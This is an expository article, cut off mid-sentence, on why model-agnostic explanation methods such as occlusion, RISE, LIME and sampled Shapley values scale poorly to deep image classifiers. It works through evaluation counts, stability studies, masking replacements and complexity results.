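# Why model-agnostic explanation methods scale poorly to deep networks and image inputs

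## Model-agnostic explanation and the argument against it for image networks

Model-agnostic explanation methods explain the output of a trained machine-learning model without looking inside it. They change the model's input, run the model again, and infer from the outputs which parts of the input mattered. Since they need only inputs and outputs, the same procedure works on a decision tree, a regression or a neural network. They belong to the field of explainable AI, which tries to explain to people why a model produced a particular result. Such an explanation might help a doctor decide whether to trust a diagnosis, or help an engineer find a fault.

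Model-agnostic explanation is easy to carry out on a table with ten columns, but harder on deep neural networks that classify images. Each run of such a network takes billions of arithmetic steps, and an image has tens of thousands of pixels whose effect one might want to test. A single pixel position also may not be a sensible thing to score.

### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list. A common input size is 224 × 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixel positions. Each position holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network receives 150,528 numbers. An explanation method can score either the positions or the separate numbers. A *variable* is any unit of input that receives an importance score, such as a pixel position, a larger region of the image, or a column in a table.

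ResNet-50, for example, is a widely used network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. *Models and pre-trained weights*, part of the documentation for the software library PyTorch, gives the steps for running such a classifier. The user loads the network, then prepares the image by resizing it, cutting out the central 224 by 224 pixel square and rescaling the colour values. The user then runs the network and converts its score for each category into probabilities that add up to one. The category with the highest probability is the prediction.

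Running the network means doing a *forward pass*, which carries the input through the network's layers to the output. A layer multiplies its inputs by weights fixed during training, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. The results, called the layer's *activations*, are the next layer's input. ResNet-50 has 25,557,032 weights and other trained parameters, and PyTorch lists one forward pass at 4.09 billion operations. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k* gives nearly the same figure in multiply-add steps, so each "operation" is one multiplication and one addition. No human can follow a calculation that long, which is why people want explanation methods. One run of the model on one input is an *evaluation*, the natural unit for counting how much computation an explanation needs.

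### Two ways to sort explanation methods

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, sort explanation methods by which models they work on and how much they explain. A *model-agnostic* method relates inputs to outputs and works on any model. A *model-specific* method also uses internals such as weights, activations or gradients, so it works only on models that have them. A gradient is a list of derivatives, one per input number, each measuring how fast the output would change if that number changed slightly. A neural network's gradient is computed all at once in a *backward pass*, which works from the output back to the inputs.

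Papers label these methods differently. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) calls the same two groups white-box and black-box methods. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) also applies the label "model-agnostic" to Integrated Gradients, a method that collects gradients along a path of inputs. By Koenen and Wright's definition, it is model-specific, because a user who sees only outputs cannot run it. Their stricter usage is better for discussing how much computation a method needs, since a gradient, unlike an output, gives information about every variable at once.

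Most model-agnostic methods sample some data, alter it, get the model's predictions for the altered data, and aggregate the results. Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes this pattern in its chapter *Methods Overview*. Suppose a network assigns the label "dog" to a photograph with probability 0.90. Painting the dog's head grey lowers the probability to 0.30, while painting a patch of sky grey instead lowers it only to 0.89, so the prediction depends much more on the head than on that patch of sky. Replacing part of an image with a neutral value is called *masking*. Occlusion, RISE and LIME, the best-known masking methods for images, differ in which parts they mask and how they combine the outputs.

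The other distinction is between *local* explanations, which account for one prediction, and *global* ones, which describe the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Koenen and Wright illustrate it with the linear model, where the prediction ŷ is a weighted sum of p input variables:

ŷ = β₀ + x₁β₁ + … + xₚβₚ

The coefficients β₁ to βₚ describe how strongly each variable affects predictions for any input, so they are global. The products x₁β₁ to xₚβₚ are local, because they give what each variable added to the prediction for one input.

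The two can differ widely. In an invented example, a model predicts daily bicycle rentals as 1,000 + 150 × temperature − 40 × wind speed. On a day with 20 degrees and a wind speed of 10, temperature adds 3,000 rentals and wind subtracts 400, for a prediction of 3,600. On a day with 2 degrees and a wind speed of 30, temperature adds 300 and wind subtracts 1,200, for a prediction of 100. The coefficients are the same on both days, but temperature has the larger effect on the first prediction and wind on the second. A list of such local contributions, with one score per variable for one output, is called an *attribution*.

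A deep network has no single coefficient for each input, so a method has to construct both kinds of explanation. The two distinctions are independent of each other and give four combinations:

| | Local: one prediction | Global: a whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| **Model-agnostic** | Masking methods; Shapley values, which average a variable's contribution over all orders of adding variables | Permutation importance, the loss of accuracy when one variable's values are shuffled across the dataset |
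| **Model-specific** | Gradients; layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers to the inputs | Feature visualization, which synthesizes images that strongly activate a chosen part of the network; concept-based methods, which test for human concepts inside it |

### Why people want model-agnostic methods

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made the original case for explaining a model without using its internals in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. At the time, the usual way to get explanations was to use only models simple enough to read, such as short decision trees. They argued that such simple models are too inflexible to be useful for images and sound. If the explanation is a separate procedure, engineers can use the most accurate model and replace it later without users having to learn a new kind of explanation.

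Using the same explanation procedure for different models also lets people compare them. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain how two programs that classify sentences as positive or negative handled the sentence "This is not bad." One was a logistic regression on single words, and the other was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, working on numerical codes that have no meaning to a reader. The two have almost nothing in common internally, but LIME described both with a weight for each word. For the LSTM, it gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", since only the two words together make the sentence positive.

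The example also shows that an explanation can use different units from the model's own. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise used *superpixels* to explain a network that takes raw pixels as input. Superpixels are connected groups of similar pixels that a person can recognize as part of an object.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of explanation methods for models that read microscope images of tissue, points out that masking methods need neither gradients nor weights and therefore work even on "black-box vendor models". *A Comparative Study of Explainable AI Methods* (Devireddy, 2025) makes the same point about proprietary systems. A hospital that buys a diagnostic product may only be able to send in images and read off results, in which case it can't use a faster method that needs the weights.

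Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that local explanations of a flexible model may be inconsistent with one another, because the model can use the same variable differently in different cases. They also conceded that the whole model may be hard to understand, and that a black-box model may be unacceptable where law or ethics demands an exact explanation. They did not discuss computing time as a challenge.

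### Koenen and Wright's argument

Computing time is where Koenen and Wright start. They are statisticians in Bremen, and their paper presents innsight, a package for the statistical language R that explains neural networks mainly by using the networks' internals. In the introduction they call model-agnostic methods "barely applicable to modern deep neural networks". Their reasoning fits into four premises:

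1. Many model-agnostic methods evaluate the model repeatedly on changed inputs.
2. The number of evaluations grows with the number of variables.
3. One evaluation of a deep network is expensive.
4. Global scores per variable do not suit images, because a pixel's importance depends on its neighbours, which vary from image to image, more than on its position.

The first three premises form an objection about compute. An explanation that requires N evaluations, each using c units of compute, uses about N × c units in total. Image inputs increase N, and deep networks c.

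In the same paper, Koenen and Wright trained a network to judge whether a skin lesion is malignant, using a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and ten numbers that encode the patient's age, gender and the lesion's place on the body. A method that hides one variable at a time would need ten masked evaluations of this network to cover the patient data and 50,176 to cover the pixel positions.

Premise 4 would hold even with unlimited computation. In a table of patients, the age column holds an age in every row, so readers can interpret the average effect of age. The pixel in row 100 and column 80 may show fur in one photograph and sky in the next, so its average effect is hard to interpret. Similarly, *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) presents permutation importance as a tool for models whose inputs people designed by hand, and separately discusses deep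 networks, which learn their own features from raw data.

Koenen and Wright then argue for local model-specific methods by elimination. They count the heavy computation against model-agnostic methods in general, and the variation between images against global scores for each pixel. They also set aside global model-specific methods, because feature visualization requires a further optimization procedure and concept-based methods require a dataset with labelled concepts. Local model-specific methods fill what they describe as the remaining gap. These methods need only the model and the input being explained, and in Koenen and Wright's account they require a single forward pass and a modified backward pass.

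Concern about the amount of computation is widespread. Innani and colleagues name two main practical constraints on masking methods in pathology. The first is computation, since RISE-type methods need thousands of forward passes per slide. The second is that a greyed-out or blacked-out patch does not look like any real tissue. *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (2026) contains much the same two warnings for wildlife images. Both works are reviews, though, and these are summary judgements rather than measurements.

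### Which steps are arithmetic and which are empirical

The size of the image is arithmetic, and so is the rule that total cost is the number of evaluations times the cost of each. Premise 1 comes close to following from the definition. Someone who can see only a model's outputs has no way to learn how they depend on the input except by collecting outputs for different inputs. (Koenen and Wright still write "many" methods, not all.)

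Premise 2 is partly a matter of counting and partly empirical. If a method follows a fixed rule, such as hiding each variable once, anyone can count the evaluations it needs. But several methods sample randomly and let the user choose the number of evaluations. More evaluations make the explanation more accurate but take more computation, and only experiments can show how many are enough.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim that includes a judgement. A network's design determines how many operations it needs, and the most demanding classifier on PyTorch's list needs about 250 times as many as ResNet-50. The time these operations take also depends on the hardware, and whether that is too long is a judgement that varies with who is waiting. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) reports one set of measurements on remote-sensing images in which LIME took 28.63 seconds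 and layer-wise relevance propagation took 0.38. That difference would matter less in an overnight audit than in a live service.

Premise 4 is an empirical claim about images and the networks that process them. It is most plausible for photographs in which objects can appear anywhere in the frame. It would be less plausible for a collection of aligned images, where a given position always shows the same thing.

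Koenen and Wright do not test the empirical steps in this argument, which they use to motivate their software, innsight. The runtime experiments they describe compare six packages on methods that use a network's internals. Innsight also gives access to LIME and Shapley values, so they do not treat the model-agnostic approach as useless.

The argument also relies on two assumptions beyond its premises. The first is that each pixel position is a variable, which gives the figure of 50,176. An explanation that uses superpixels has far fewer variables. The second is that the person seeking an explanation has access to the network's internals, which local model-specific methods need in order to fill the gap.

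## How many evaluations masking methods need

The figure of 50,176 evaluations comes from hiding one pixel position at a time, which is rarely useful because a single pixel barely changes a classifier's output. *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021), a study of networks that search telescope images for galaxies whose gravity bends light, calls the effect negligible and masks larger regions instead. Occlusion, RISE and LIME also hide larger regions, and all three run the model many times, as premise 1 states. Premise 2, that the number of runs has to grow with the number of variables, needs more analysis.

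A tiny example shows how the three methods differ. Take the photograph of the dog again, and suppose a method can hide only the head and one patch of sky. The probabilities are invented:

| Visible | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|
| Head and sky | 0.90 |
| Head only | 0.89 |
| Sky only | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

### Occlusion

Occlusion slides a grey square across the image and records how the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to check whether a classifier really locates an object or relies on its surroundings. The steps are:

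1. Run the network on the unaltered image x and note the score s(x) for the category of interest.
2. Cover one window of the image with grey and run the network again.
3. Give that window the drop in score as its attribution.
4. Move the window by a fixed number of pixels, called the *stride*, and repeat until it has covered the image.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, write the masked image and the attribution as

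x̄ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + r ⊙ m  and  A = s(x) − s(x̄)

Here m is 1 inside the window and 0 elsewhere, r is the replacement image (plain grey in this case), and ⊙ multiplies two images position by position. In the example, the head gets 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and the sky gets 0.90 − 0.89 = 0.01.

A window w pixels wide that moves with stride t over a 224 by 224 image has (224 − w)/t + 1 positions in each direction, and the number of masked evaluations is the square of that:

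| Window width | Stride | Positions per direction | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 21 | 441 |
| 16 | 8 | 27 | 729 |
| 29 | 3 | 66 | 4,356 |
| 16 | 1 | 209 | 43,681 |

The stride matters much more than the width of the window, since halving it roughly quadruples the number of evaluations. Agarwal and Nguyen found a stride of 1 "prohibitively slow", so they used the 29-pixel window with stride 3 and enlarged the resulting 66 by 66 map to the size of the image. The RISE paper used the 64-pixel window with stride 8 to compare RISE with occlusion.

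The number of evaluations occlusion needs depends on how finely the user wants to map the image. A user who knows what to look for may need very few. In the telescope study, the researchers hid rings 5 pixels wide around the central galaxy, with radii from 0 to 50 pixels, because the distorted images of background galaxies appear at a characteristic distance from the centre. Increasing the radius one pixel at a time takes 51 evaluations.

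The width of the window still affects the map. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the gradient-based method of that name, compares windows from 10 to 90 pixels wide and finds 35 a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Occlusion involves no random choices, so the same settings always give the same map. Its main weakness is that it hides only one window at a time. If a photograph shows two dogs, hiding either one leaves the other in view, and both may get a score near zero. RISE and LIME instead hide many regions at once, in random combinations.

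### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel λ as the network's average score over all random masks that leave that pixel visible:

S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

Here I is the image, M is a random mask and f is the network's score. Nobody can run every possible mask, so RISE estimates the average from N of them:

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

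In words, RISE adds up the masks, each weighted by the score the network gave to the masked image, and divides by the number of times it expects a pixel to be visible. The masks come from a coarse grid:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and make each cell visible with probability one half.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with smooth transitions between cells.
3. Cut out a 224 by 224 piece at a random offset, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time.

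In the dog example, the head scores 0.895, the average of 0.90 and 0.89. The sky scores 0.60, the average of 0.90 and 0.30. The sky's score is high for a patch that hardly matters because half of the masks that show the sky also show the head. Only the differences between scores in a RISE map are informative.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16, an older classifier, and 8,000 for ResNet-50. They chose both numbers by trial. Budgets of this size are still normal. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid.

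The number of masks RISE needs depends on how much the results from individual masks vary, because RISE estimates an average, much as an opinion poll does. The RISE paper justifies its coarse grid partly by the number of possible masks. Hiding pixels independently allows 2 to the power of 50,176 masks, and the paper says that a larger space requires more samples. That is true, but the size of the space can't determine how many samples are needed, since even a 7 by 7 grid allows more than 500 trillion masks, of which 8,000 are a tiny fraction.

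### LIME

LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on masked versions of one image. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for any kind of classifier. For images, it works like this:

1. Divide the image into d superpixels.
2. Draw random masks z, each a list of d ones and zeros that makes every superpixel visible or hidden.
3. Paint the hidden superpixels grey, or in their own average colour, and run the network on the result.
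4. Give each masked image a weight that is larger the more it resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's score from the ones and zeros. Its coefficients are the attributions.

XAI Tutorials' *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* illustrates step 3 with a photograph of a parrot. Hiding the superpixels on the bird's head lowers the network's confidence from 0.833 to 0.648, while hiding less important ones changes it little or not at all.

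The fit in step 5 chooses a constant v₀ and coefficients v to minimize

Σ π(z) · (f(x_z) − v₀ − v·z)² + λ‖v‖²,  with π(z) = exp(−h(z)/σ²)

where x_z is the masked image, h(z) is the number of hidden superpixels, and σ is the *kernel width*, which controls how fast the weight falls as the mask hides more. The last term of the sum is a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. With equal weights and no penalty, the dog example gives 0.72 for the head and 0.13 for the sky. The sky does better than under occlusion because hiding it matters more once the head is gone. (KernelSHAP, a way of estimating Shapley values, fits the same regression with different weights and without the penalty.)

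Agarwal and Nguyen list the original software's defaults as 50 superpixels and 1,000 masks, and Ribeiro and colleagues mention 5,000 masks in an example.

### Why the budget follows the number of variables

A simplified model gives a rough idea of how many random masks are enough. Suppose the network's score is just the share of variables that are visible,

f(z) = (z₁ + … + z_d) / d

where each z is 1 or 0 with probability one half. Revealing one variable then raises the score by 1/d. To estimate this effect from N random masks, one can take the average score of the masks that show the variable and subtract the average score of those that hide it. Each group contains about N/2 masks.

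The difference is noisy because the other variables switch on and off at the same time. A single variable has a variance of 1/4, so the score has a variance of about d · 1/(4d²) = 1/(4d). An average over N/2 masks has a variance of 1/(2dN), and the difference between two such averages has twice that, 1/(dN). Dividing the effect by the standard deviation of the noise gives

(1/d) / (1/√(dN)) = √(N/d)

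If the effect should be three times as large as its typical error, N has to be 9d:

| Variables | d | Masks needed for a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 grid | 49 | 441 |
| 14 × 14 grid | 196 | 1,764 |
| Single pixels | 50,176 | 451,584 |

The ratio of 3 is a convention, and the calculation assumes that all variables contribute equally, that their contributions add up, and that the masks hide them independently. Real networks most clearly violate the assumption that contributions add up. For example, an eye may matter only while the snout is also visible. Such interactions act as extra noise, which increases the number of masks needed. RISE's formula also adds some noise that the calculation leaves out. It divides by the expected number of times a pixel is visible rather than the actual number, so a pixel that happens to be visible more often gets a higher score whether or not it matters.

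If contributions add up, however, comparing two averages uses more evaluations than necessary. A regression like LIME's takes into account which other variables were visible, and without the penalty it could recover all d contributions exactly from d + 1 well-chosen masks. That is a ninth of the previous estimate, but it is still proportional to d, because d unrelated numbers can't be worked out from fewer than d measurements.

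The more serious objection is that the numbers are related, since often only a few regions matter. If k of the d variables each contribute 1/k and the rest contribute nothing, the same calculation gives a ratio of √(N/k). Ten important regions would then need about 90 masks for a ratio of 3, regardless of the number of unimportant regions. Picking out those ten takes somewhat more masks, because the largest chance error grows with the number of candidates, but the number of masks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

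Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar importance. Averaging the noisy scores of single pixels within blocks of 16 by 16 reduces the noise by a factor of 16, which lowers the number of masks needed from 451,584 to 1,764. A 14 by 14 grid needs the same number, and the averaged map is just as coarse. RISE uses smooth masks from the start, which also avoids speckled images. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a network may react erratically to such images.

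Premise 2 therefore seems right if "variables" means the separate details that a map has to show, but it is wrong if the word means the pixels in the image, because a coarse map of a large photograph needs no more evaluations than an equally coarse map of a small one.

### How much the maps change between runs

Measurements on real networks are less reassuring than the formula above, which predicts a seemingly comfortable ratio of almost 13 for 8,000 masks on a 7 by 7 grid.

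Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, ran RISE three times per image on ResNet-50, with a new set of 32,768 masks each time. They counted a map as converged if the distance between the runs fell below a threshold, which happened for only 389 of 1,000 images. One goldfish photograph stayed far above the threshold at the standard settings. It converged when each mask showed a tenth of the cells instead of half, but only as the number of masks approached 32,768. Even for an image that converged, some pairs of runs were still too far apart at the usual 8,000 masks. They didn't try more than 32,768 masks, which they considered infeasible in practice.

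The figure of 389 depends heavily on the threshold. Brunke and colleagues set the threshold at the peak of the distribution of distances across the same 1,000 images, so a large share of images was bound to fail it, though they checked by eye that it separated similar maps from dissimilar ones.

In *GeoXplain* (2026), which presents a tool for explaining AI weather models, the average correlation between RISE maps made from independent sets of masks rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. This is consistent with ordinary sampling noise. If two maps share a signal and the variance of their noise is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of masks, their correlation should be N/(N + c) for some constant c. The correlation at 32 masks implies that c is about 500, which predicts a correlation of 0.67 at 1,024 masks. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.95 would take about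 9,500 masks. However, the test covered only nine cases, and *GeoXplain* describes it as preliminary.

Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that RISE sometimes produces noisy maps, especially when an image contains objects of different sizes. Their benchmark scores barely changed across three runs, but each score is an average over a whole dataset, so errors in individual maps largely cancel out.

LIME looks worse. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME on 100 photographs with ten random seeds each and compared the top 20 superpixels from each run. They measured overlap as the number of superpixels two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. At the default kernel width of 0.25, the overlap was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 masks, so two runs agreed on roughly 11 of the 20. In one example, it was below 0.4 with 16,384 masks.

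Using too few masks only partly explains LIME's instability. Tan and colleagues trace much of it to the weights LIME gives the masks. With σ = 0.25, a mask that hides one superpixel has a weight of exp(−16), or about one ten-millionth. A mask that hides 10 out of 20 has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A random mask hides about half of the superpixels, and the chance that it hides at most one of 20 is about 2 in 100,000. Almost all the evaluations therefore have almost no effect on the fit, and the regularization penalty pulls the coefficients to nearly zero. In their experiments, LIME became more stable when they removed the weights.

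Tan and colleagues also rewrote LIME so that it draws masks in proportion to their weight and then treats them all equally. They prove that the number of masks sufficient for this version grows with the fifth power of d, while their bound for the original grows exponentially. Both are upper bounds, so they don't show that LIME needs that many masks. In the experiments, the rewritten version gave stable maps with 200 to 400 masks. At the default kernel width, however, their formula gives each superpixel only about a one in nine million chance of being hidden. Nearly all of a few hundred masks would then show the unaltered photograph, so the maps could be stable without containing any information.

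Other work finds the same instability in LIME. In *SAM* (2020), LIME's maps changed with the random seed and the number of masks. *BayLIME* (2020) points out that running the model takes up most of LIME's time, so the obvious way to speed LIME up is to use fewer masks, but this makes repeated runs agree even less.

Stability can also mean how little a map changes when the image changes very slightly. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Does Explainability Transfer?* for 13 methods on eight networks. On ResNet-50, where lower scores are more stable, RISE scored 0.33, occlusion 0.94 and LIME 1.31. RISE also had the best average rank across all eight networks. The test used a single random seed, so it doesn't contradict the findings on repeated runs. RISE's maps were by far the most diffuse, which may partly explain its stability, since a nearly flat map has little that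 could change.

### What to put in place of hidden pixels

An image classifier needs a value at every pixel position, so a masking method must replace the pixels it hides, and the choice of replacement affects the map. If the replacement is black, hiding a black part of the image changes nothing, and that part gets no importance even if the network relies on it. Brunke and colleagues compared black, grey, white and blurred replacements, using only images where RISE had converged. For one photograph of a bird, one replacement made the left wing stand out and another the feet. More masks would not remove this kind of disagreement.

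Grey and blur also leave information behind. Agarwal and Nguyen took 1,000 photographs of birds, replaced exactly the area of the bird in each, and tested whether a classifier still named the right species:

| Replacement for the bird | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

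The bird's outline remains visible under blur, grey or noise. Blurring whole photographs did not reliably erase their content either, since confidence in the correct category still averaged 0.32 over 2,000 images.

Masked images are also unlike the images the network was trained on, so its output can change more because the picture is strange than because part of it is hidden. Agarwal and Nguyen give the example of a freight car that the network recognized with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square reduced this to 0.391. When LIME's grey patches left the car in view and covered much of the background, the probability fell to 0.003. Petsiuk and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon.

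This also seems to contribute to LIME's instability. Agarwal and Nguyen collected 100,000 of LIME's greyed-out images and found that the network classified about 20.5% of them as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom), three of its 1,000 categories. If nearly every masked image gets a probability close to zero for the true category, whichever parts are hidden, the regression has almost no variation to fit and the map looks random.

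They propose filling the hidden area with an *inpainter*, a second neural network that generates plausible content from the surroundings. On average, inpainting made LIME's maps agree better across five batches of 500 masks, although plain LIME did better on many images of birds and medium-sized objects. Inpainting also slightly reduced the error rate when the maps were used to locate objects, from 28.05% to 26.55% for LIME and from 41.9% to 38.95% for occlusion.

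Inpainting adds a second model to every evaluation. Each mask hides a different area and needs its own filling, so if the inpainter adds g per image, the total rises from N × c to N × (c + g). Agarwal and Nguyen put the inpainter's time at 0.2 seconds for a 512 by 512 image on a graphics processor. At that speed, filling the 4,356 windows of their occlusion setting one after another would take more than 14 minutes, not counting the classifier's time.

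An inpainter also has to suit the images, and it can fail. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only a bird and asked for a new background, the one they used added feathers and beaks to the scenery. A convincing filling can still mislead, because a part that the inpainter can guess from its surroundings will tend to look unimportant even if the network relies on it. When the window covered part of the freight car, the inpainter completed the car, and the probability fell less than it had with grey.

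## Exact and sampled Shapley values on images

In the dog example, occlusion gives the head a score of 0.60, LIME's regression gives 0.72, and RISE gives 0.895. The network is the same each time, but the scores differ because the methods compare different masked images. Shapley values average over all possible comparisons, so nobody has to choose among them. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In machine learning, explanations that use Shapley values are called SHAP.

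### The formula and a worked example

A *coalition* is the set of variables left visible in one masked image. If v(S) is the network's output when only the variables in coalition S are visible, the Shapley value of variable i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out i, |S| is the number of variables in S, and d is the total number of variables. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the contribution i makes when it joins S. The formula therefore gives i's average contribution when the variables are added one at a time in random order.

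So far, the dog's body has always been visible. Suppose a method can hide the body too, which adds four more invented probabilities:

| Also visible | Body visible | Body hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Head and sky | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Head only | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Sky only | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Three regions can appear in six different orders. If the head comes first, it raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.62. If the sky comes next, it adds nothing, and the body then adds the remaining 0.28. All six orders give:

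| Order of appearance | Head | Body | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, sky, body | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Head, body, sky | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Sky, head, body | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Sky, body, head | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Body, head, sky | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Body, sky, head | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.64 | 0.195 | 0.045 |

The formula gives the same result. For the head, it is 0.60/3 + 0.60/6 + 0.84/6 + 0.60/3 = 0.64.

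Occlusion uses only the orders in which a region comes last, so it fails on a photograph with two dogs. If one dog is enough for a probability of 0.90 and the probability without any dog is zero, each dog contributes 0.90 when it is added before the other and nothing when it is added after it. Occlusion therefore gives each dog a score of zero, while the Shapley value averages over all orders and gives each 0.45.

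Every row of the table adds up to 0.88, the difference in output between the fully visible and the fully hidden image, so the Shapley values do too. They also have three other properties: variables that make the same contribution to every coalition get equal values, a variable that never changes the output gets zero, and the values for a sum of two models are the sums of the values for each. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) recall in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that no other attribution has all four properties. But the properties hold for whatever v the user has chosen, and painting hidden regions black instead of grey gives a different v and different Shapley values. The user still has to decide what to put in place of hidden pixels.

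### Exact computation

The exact calculation needs v for every coalition, and d variables have 2 to the power of d coalitions. At an assumed speed of 1,000 evaluations per second, this takes:

| Variables | Coalitions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 regions | 65,536 | about a minute |
| 30 regions | 1.07 billion | 12 days |
| 50 superpixels | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36,000 years |
| 196 patches | 10⁵⁹ | 3 × 10⁴⁸ years |
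| 50,176 pixels | a number with 15,105 digits | – |

For some models, a shortcut computes the Shapley values directly from the weights. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) worked out when to expect one in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*. They define v(S) as the model's average output when the variables in S keep their values and the others vary at random. They prove that if the variables are independent of one another, computing the Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output over all inputs.

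One direction of the proof is short because the Shapley values add up to the output for the input being explained minus the average output. Anyone who has them can therefore compute the average output with one more evaluation of the model.

For the other direction, take inputs that are either 0 or 1. The weights in the Shapley formula depend only on the size of a coalition, so it is enough to know vₖ, the sum of v over all coalitions of size k. For a model with n variables, these sums satisfy

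Σₖ zᵏ · vₖ = (1 + z)ⁿ · E_z

Here E_z is the model's average output after raising each variable's probability of taking its observed value from p to (p + z)/(1 + z). Each positive z gives one equation, so n + 1 different values of z are enough to solve for all n + 1 sums. Solving for the sums twice, with the variable of interest fixed first at one value and then at the other, gives its Shapley value.

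Average outputs are easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees, so Shapley values for these models are too. For logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped function, computing either the average output or the Shapley values is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Computer scientists believe no algorithm can do this in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A logistic regression is equivalent to a single artificial neuron with an S-shaped activation, so the difficulty already arises in models much simpler than deep networks.

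The theorem doesn't directly cover grey masking, where hidden variables take one fixed value, so there is no average to compute. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, cover this case using weighted voting. Suppose three voters have 3, 3 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 6. The voter with 1 vote can never change the result. With many voters, checking whether someone is powerless is known to be hard. They show how to build, for any such vote, a small sigmoid network that imitates it and in which a voter's Shapley value exceeds a certain threshold only if the voter has some power. A fast algorithm for computing exact Shapley values on sigmoid networks would therefore also solve the voting problem.

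Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied when exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently for networks whose weights and activations can only be −1 or +1. The problem is hard even with a single hidden layer, but it becomes tractable at any depth if the number of neurons per layer stays below a fixed limit. However, the time their method needs grows exponentially with layer width, and the first layer of ResNet-50 outputs 802,816 numbers.

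### What the hardness results rule out

These results assume that the algorithm receives the entire model, including its weights, so gradient-based methods can't compute exact Shapley values quickly for every network any more than model-agnostic methods can. Gradient-based methods that need only one backward pass compute something other than exact Shapley values.

The results also concern the worst case. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm works for all networks of a given kind, but a particular trained network might be easier.

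Most importantly for practice, these results apply to exact values and do not rule out estimating those values by sampling. What sampling can guarantee depends on how error is measured. It can guarantee an *additive* error, which is a fixed margin such as 0.05 either way. A *relative* error is a percentage of the true value, which is much harder to guarantee when that value is close to zero.

*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that accept an input if it meets at least one of several conditions, each of which requires certain variables to be 1. The paper proves, again under widely believed assumptions, that no fast randomized method can guarantee a small relative error in the Shapley values, even if no condition involves more than two variables. For classifiers of this general kind, it is also hard to decide which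 of two variables has the higher Shapley value. A network with one hidden layer can compute such a classifier, so the same limits apply to networks in the worst case. These limits matter most for variables with tiny attributions, which include nearly all individual pixels.

### Permutation sampling

The simplest sampler follows the table of orderings above, but uses only a random selection of them:

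1. Hide every variable and run the network.
2. Draw a random ordering of the variables.
3. Reveal them one at a time in that order, running the network after each step, and credit each change in the output to the variable that has just appeared.
4. Repeat with new orderings and average each variable's credits.

One ordering takes d + 1 evaluations. Ten orderings take 1,970 evaluations for 196 patches and 501,770 for 50,176 pixel positions.

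In the dog example, the contributions of both head and sky have a standard deviation of about 0.09 across orderings, so an average over only ten orderings has a typical error of 0.03. That is accurate enough for the head, whose value is 0.64, but not for the sky, whose value is 0.045 and depends almost entirely on how often the order "body, sky, head" is sampled.

A standard result on averages, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a guarantee for any network. If the output is a probability, every contribution lies between −1 and 1, and

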